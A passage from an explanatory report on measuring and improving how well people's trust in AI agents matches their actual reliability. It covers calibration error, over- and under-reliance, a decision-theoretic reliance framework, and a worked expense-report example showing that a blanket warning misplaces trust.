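| Hedged wording | AI search answers | Proposal |
| Warnings about limits | A skin-lesion classifier | Proposal |
| Success rates by type of case | Models on three kinds of task | Proposal |
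| Practice with known answers | Simulated AI verdicts | Proposal |
| Approval before actions | Claude Code | Tested, with poor results for dangerous commands |
| Previews of actions | OpenClaw | Users want them, but their effect on errors is untested |
| Warnings triggered by estimated trust | A chatbot prototype | Proposal |

Rabanser and colleagues list as an open question whether showing people an agent's measured reliability would calibrate their trust better than showing them its stated confidence.

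### Measuring whether trust has improved

Researchers testing a new design should randomly assign people to use the agent with or without the design, on tasks whose answers the researchers know. They should ask participants for the probability that the agent will succeed, because a trust rating such as "5 out of 7" can't be compared with a success rate.

With a stochastic system, the right answer depends on when Maria is asked. Before she has seen a report, it is the agent's success probability on that task, which researchers can estimate by running the task many times in advance. Once she has read the report, the question is whether that particular report is right.

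A common summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort people's estimates into groups of similar size, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{average estimate}_m - \text{success rate}_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of estimates in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. This can hide serious errors. If Maria says 84% for every report, her calibration error is zero, but grouping the reports by type gives an error of 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 44 = 17.6 points.

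Researchers should measure reliance on right and wrong outputs separately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this for cases where a person first disagrees with the AI. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that they don't switch to. Both can be high at once. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people didn't switch in about half of the cases where the AI was right, but switched in about a third of those where it was wrong.

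*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared showing people explanations written by a language model with showing them probabilities. People who saw explanations agreed with 84% of the AI's correct predictions but recovered from only 16% of its wrong ones. For people who saw probabilities, the figures were 76% and 38%. Measuring only agreement would have missed this possible weakness of the explanations. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that either design is better.

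These measures also wrongly treat every accepted error as a bad decision. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right and the user has no better source, accepting it is sensible even when it turns out wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses whichever source is likely to give the better result.

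The framework divides people's losses into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, for example because they misjudge its overall accuracy. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, which means making poor use of the information about each one. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate the best result someone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the participant did, and count any shortfall from that result as discrimination loss.

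They applied this to a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI too often, but correcting that alone would have helped them little, because most of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

### A warning that lowers trust everywhere

Suppose Maria's interface adds the message "This agent can make mistakes" to every report. She again decides whether to do each of 100 reports by hand for €40 or give it to the agent and check the result. On average, the agent costs €22 for a card-receipt report and €99 for a handwritten one. The agent is cheaper than working by hand only when its chance of success is above about 82%.

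Without the message, her estimates average 94% for both kinds of report. They vary slightly from report to report for irrelevant reasons, and she gives the agent 90 of the 100 reports. The message lowers her average estimate to 84%, and she gives the agent 60. A third version of the interface replaces the message with success rates for each kind of report.

| | No message | General warning | Success rates by type |
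|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, card receipts (really 95%) | 94% | 84% | 93% |
| Average estimate, handwritten (really 40%) | 94% | 84% | 50% |
| Average error by type | 11.6 points | 17.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Card-receipt reports given to the agent | 72 | 48 | 70 |
| Handwritten reports given to the agent | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Saving over doing everything by hand | €234 | €156 | €1,260 |
| Lost by delegating too much or too little | €590 | €360 | €180 |
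| Lost by delegating the wrong reports | €616 | €924 | €0 |

The last three rows in each column add up to €1,440, the most she could save by delegating all the card-receipt reports and nothing else. (Guo and colleagues would also divide the losses by the gap between this and the best result from treating every report alike.)

The warning brings Maria's overall estimate to 84%, the agent's actual success rate across all reports. It would look successful in a study that measured only general trust, or in one that tested only handwritten reports, where her overtrust falls from 54 points to 44. But she now undertrusts the agent by 11 points on card receipts, and she is no better at choosing which reports to delegate. A test that includes both kinds of report would reveal this. The comparison that Kaddour and colleagues made for agents would also reveal it, because her estimates fall by ten points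 on good and bad reports alike.

A fair test also needs enough failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in over-reliance from 40% to 30%, researchers need about 350 wrong outputs in each group, even if every decision is independent. At the agent's natural failure rate on card receipts, they would need about 7,000 reports per group to get that many. They can plant extra errors, but they should weight the results by how often the agent really fails. Otherwise, they may recommend a warning that helps only because the agent in their experiment was wrong half the time.
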